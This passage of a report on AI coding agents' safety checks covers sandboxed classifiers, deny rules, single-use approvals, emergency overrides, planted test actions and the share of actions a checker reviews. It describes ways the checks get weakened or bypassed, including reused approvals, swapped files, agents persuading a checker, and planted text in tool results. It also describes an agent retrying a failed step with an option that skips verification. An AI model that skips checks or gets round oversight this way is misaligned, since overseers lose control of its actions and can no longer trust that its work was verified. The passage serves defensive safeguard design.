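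In one test, the user asked for a database update, but the command also deleted three tables. Caper recorded that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model refused. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the program that did the update.

The researchers built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool destroyed a file, and paired each with a harmless task that used the same command. Under Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in damage. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier, the figure fell to 6.9%. In its own test program, Caper wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless tasks, while the same model without the record of effects blocked 61.8%. The researchers designed both Caper and this test, but Caper also did best on another team's benchmark, where 6.7% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% for auto mode.

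Caper takes a median of 3.2 seconds per verdict and about half a second to manage the sandbox, so 200 approved commands would take roughly 12 minutes longer. It also cannot undo anything that leaves the sandbox, such as a sent email. A tool could also behave well during the trial and cause harm later.

### Enforcing the check from outside

Telling an agent to ask before it does something dangerous is weak protection. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave three language models that instruction and asked each to judge 150 proposed actions five times. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous actions.

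Jing then tested a system that keeps the decision to approve an action outside the model. One program checks each proposed action, another runs only approved actions, and a third reviews the log. On a benchmark of 313 cases, the attack success rate fell from 98.3% with no controls to 7.7% with the full system. Much of the improvement came from an operating-system sandbox, without which 30.8% of attacks succeeded. The system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks, enough to make many users look for a way around it. Jing designed both the system and the benchmark, so an independent test might be less favourable.

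The Codex sandbox is also outside the model's control. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the operating system enforces the sandbox and that the agent has no network access by default. A model that misreads its instructions still cannot cross those limits by itself.

An agent might also persuade a checker to approve something. To prevent this, Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the classifier reads. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because they may contain text that an attacker planted. Removing those results can hide information the classifier needs. For example, a command to cancel job 4812 does not show who owns the job, but an earlier result might. In Yang and colleagues' tests with stated rules, checking models missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations when they could not read earlier results and 4% when they could.

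The check also needs protection from the people who gain from speed. The market access rule did this by giving brokers exclusive control of their checks. In Claude Code, an organisation can set a deny rule that individual developers cannot remove, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that deny rules apply even in bypass mode. A project's own files cannot switch on bypass mode, so downloading someone else's code does not turn off the permission prompts.

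Other settings are easier to weaken. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, an organisation can write "soft" rules for the classifier, but a developer can add an exception that overrides them. Anyone who forgets to include "$defaults" in a custom list of block rules discards all the built-in rules of that type. Auto mode ignores some broad allow-rules, but Anthropic admits that its list of them will never be complete, and the ignored rules take effect again as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

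If only a security team can change a rule, developers must wait for that team to fix each false alarm, and a slow response gives them another reason to avoid the check.

### Applying the check to everyone

A developer who answers every prompt may finish less work than a colleague who uses bypass mode, just as careful brokers risked losing clients before the ban on naked access. If every agent in the company has to pass the same check, no developer can get ahead by skipping it.

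Companies can already do part of this. Anthropic reports that Garner Health, a US company, used central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic has also stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the classifier's extra computing, so they no longer save money by avoiding the classifier. But a default is much weaker than a requirement because users can change it.

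Nobody seems to have tested whether people are less likely to bypass an agent's safeguards when the same check applies to everyone. The argument that they are comes from the stock market, where a regulator could impose a check on every competitor. A company's settings apply only to its own staff, and a rival may still let its agents run unchecked.

Central control also means that one decision can loosen the check for everybody. Before version 2.1.211 of Claude Code, the classifier let the agent send changes only to its working branch, to branches it had created and, for routine changes, to the project's main branch. It now allows almost any branch of the current project, except those whose names suggest a release or live website. The looser rule may well be sensible, since it removes false alarms, but if it is a mistake, it will affect far more people than one developer's careless allow-rule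 would.

### Narrow, logged and temporary bypasses

Codex has a good example of a narrow exception. If the reviewer refuses an action, the user can open a list of recent refusals and approve it. The approval covers one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry, taking the user's approval into account, and can refuse again. This exception is much narrower than Claude Code's "don't ask again" option for shell commands.

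Jing's tests show why the details of an approval system matter. The first version checked only the description of an approved action, so an attacker could get approval for a harmless file, swap in a different one and run it. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the file's exact contents. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to use the same approval twice. It blocked all of them once each approval expired after one use.

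Temporary permissions do not have to cause constant interruptions. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system in which agents work on a copy of the project and receive limited permissions called scoped action leases. In simulated sessions with 28,087 tool calls, the system produced 315 approval requests, compared with 8,016 under a conventional list of permitted folders and commands. Most of the reduction came from working on a copy, which alone would have cut requests to about 1,400. These figures count interruptions, so they do not show that the leases prevented harm.

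A restriction can also be lost by accident. If a user tells Claude Code not to publish anything until they have reviewed it, the classifier enforces that instruction while it remains in the conversation. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the message containing the restriction. Anthropic recommends a written rule for lasting protection.

Logs let other people see which exceptions are in use. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that companies can export records of approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections. Logs also need testing because they can lose entries. In Jing's system, 9.66% of entries were lost when two processes wrote to the log at once, and 31.32% when eight did. An auditor reading such a log might wrongly conclude that a bypass never happened.

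No one has tested whether expiry dates and logs slow the loss of an agent's safeguards. As with managed bypasses in chemical plants, the case for them rests more on common sense than on comparisons. They should require little effort. A developer with ten narrow permissions that each expire after a month would need to give ten short answers a month to renew them.

### Failing closed for irreversible actions

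Many guardrails let an action proceed if the check breaks, but Claude Code blocks an action when its classifier returns no verdict. An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that this can block many harmless actions. They replaced the usual checking model with Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage. Judged only by the number of forbidden actions that got through, which fell from ten to one out of 24, the new model would have seemed a great improvement. But the number of harmless actions blocked in another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

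It makes more sense to fail closed only where a mistake would be permanent. In the earlier example of a guardrail that fails once in a thousand calls, stopping on every failure would interrupt 18% of sessions with 200 tool calls. If ten of those calls were irreversible, and only they had to stop when the guardrail failed, the share would fall to 1%.

Deciding which actions are irreversible is difficult. A deleted file can be recovered only if the system took a snapshot just before the deletion, and a snapshot cannot undo a sent email or payment. A practical rule would be to let work continue inside a sandbox with snapshots when the checker fails, but block any action that would have effects outside it. This rule follows from how Caper works, but no experiment has compared it with blocking every action when the checker fails.

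Products also need to report a broken check accurately. Codex reports a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout does not prove the action unsafe. If auto mode is unavailable when a session starts, Claude Code switches to manual prompts. The prompts keep a check in place, but probably a weaker one, since the human testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands.

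Developers should test these arrangements by breaking the check on purpose. Jing's benchmark includes 32 such cases, among them a missing policy file and a log the system cannot write to.

### Measuring coverage and catch rate

A company needs to know both what share of actions reach the check and what share of the dangerous ones it examines are stopped, because even an accurate check can't stop actions that bypass it. Suppose a classifier stops 83% of the dangerous actions it examines, but only 63.2% of actions reach it, as in Ji and colleagues' test. If dangerous actions are as likely as others to reach the classifier, it will stop only about 52% of all dangerous actions.

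Logs can show what share of actions the checker reviewed, but they show little about what it missed, because nobody labels the dangerous actions that got through. Planted test actions can supply this information. A testing program adds a dangerous command to the record of a real session, sends it to the checker and saves the verdict, without ever running the command. Anthropic's experiment with human testers used a similar method.

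Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier. Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had never had access to. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Keeping some attacks secret matters because a company could otherwise train its classifier to recognise the test.

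Planted actions take little computing time if a machine does the checking. With a guardrail that takes half a second per action, 200 tests a week would take less than two minutes. If the true catch rate were 89%, the weekly result would normally be within about four percentage points of it. A complete failure would show up after far fewer tests. A working guardrail with that catch rate would almost never miss five planted actions in a row, so five straight misses would be strong evidence that someone had switched it off or misspelled the name of its model.

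Testing people this way is more expensive. Each planted prompt takes a reviewer about ten seconds and adds to approval fatigue.

The result also depends on which actions the tester plants. Auto mode missed 7% of Apollo's attacks after the improvements, 11% of the commands in the experiment with human testers and 17% of Anthropic's real overeager actions. A company could lower its measured miss rate by choosing easy tests, so the tests should include real mistakes from the company's own logs, selected by someone outside the product team.

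Companies should publish figures on how much their safeguards check next to their figures for speed. Anthropic's report that business users of auto mode ship 25% more code changes would be more informative if it also gave the share of their actions that the classifier checked. OpenAI already monitors latency, refusals and user overrides for its reviewer. There is no evidence yet that such reporting keeps an agent's checks in place. The best precedent is Facebook's test selection, in which the company ran fewer tests and measured how many failures it missed as a result.

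Regular testing also finds faults that careful design review may miss. Jing found four defects in the system through tests and none through design review. One had made the system stricter than intended, so it did not show up in the overall results.

### An incentive assessment for one task

Before releasing an agent, a company could borrow the German incentive assessment for machine guards. Suppose it wants an agent to update a library in its online shop overnight and install the result on a test server. The task takes 200 actions, and 14 of them need to leave the sandbox, roughly the share that Trębacz and colleagues reported. The other details are invented:

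| Step | Possible with the check working? | Gain from skipping it | Change before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code and run tests (186 actions) | Yes, inside the sandbox | None | None |
| Download packages (12 actions) | Only if someone approves each one | A whole night, if nobody is awake | Allow the company's own package server in advance |
| Install on the test server (1 action) | No, a preliminary test fails because a certificate has expired | The task succeeds | Renew the certificate and let the agent report failure |
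| Delete the old test database (1 action) | Yes, with a person's approval | Several hours | Take a backup and leave the deletion until morning |

A user who finds the agent stuck at its first download request may switch to Full Access. After the failed test, the agent might retry with an option that skips verification, as in the incident from Anthropic's log. Skipping that test saves almost no time, so an assessor who measured only time saved would overlook the incentive to skip it. That incentive is the strongest, though, because the agent cannot complete the task any other way. The most useful change is to accept an honest report of failure, since giving agents an acceptable way to stop greatly reduced cheating in several experiments.

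After these changes, only the deletion still needs a person, and it can wait. The assessment might take an hour, which is reasonable for a task the agent repeats every week but not for a single request. For open-ended work, the company could assess types of action, such as downloads and deletions, and after a few weeks compare its guesses with the log of refusals. No one has published a test of this method on agents.

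### Rigid checks and emergencies

Strict checks can make people less safe by encouraging them to find workarounds. Codex users who tired of prompts switched to Full Access, and Gusto's engineers were moving towards bypassing Claude Code's checks before the company adopted auto mode. A strict check can also block an urgent repair. If a faulty update has taken a website down, an engineer may need an agent to overwrite the live version immediately, even though a good classifier should question that kind of action.

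The usual solution is an official emergency route, so that people do not need to invent one. The Codex override comes close because it is quick, covers one action and leaves a record, but the reviewer can still refuse in a real emergency. Claude Code lets a clear request override its softer rules, so it can force-push when told to "force-push this branch" but not when told to "clean up the repo".

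Claude Code's auto mode allows no exceptions to its strictest rules, such as the one against sending private data outside the company. The user must run the command personally or switch to another mode. Switching is more dangerous, because a user who enters bypass mode for one urgent command may forget to leave it, and every later action then runs with almost no checks. A single-use approval would be safer for any action the company might sometimes need to allow.

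An official override process can still lead to a bad decision. At Sterigenics, the supervisor who approved the override misjudged the danger just as the technicians did. For an agent, the emergency screen should show what the command would change, for example by running it on a copy first, as Caper does. If the outage is too urgent for that, a second engineer could watch the live system and be ready to restore the previous version.

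No study has compared accidents among agent users with and without an emergency route, so the case for one relies on experience in other fields and evidence of workarounds. The route could also become the normal way to work, as special operating modes sometimes did on factory machines. Counting its uses would reveal this early. The route is probably serving its purpose if engineers use it twice a year, but daily use means the ordinary check is blocking work it should allow, and the company should fix the check.
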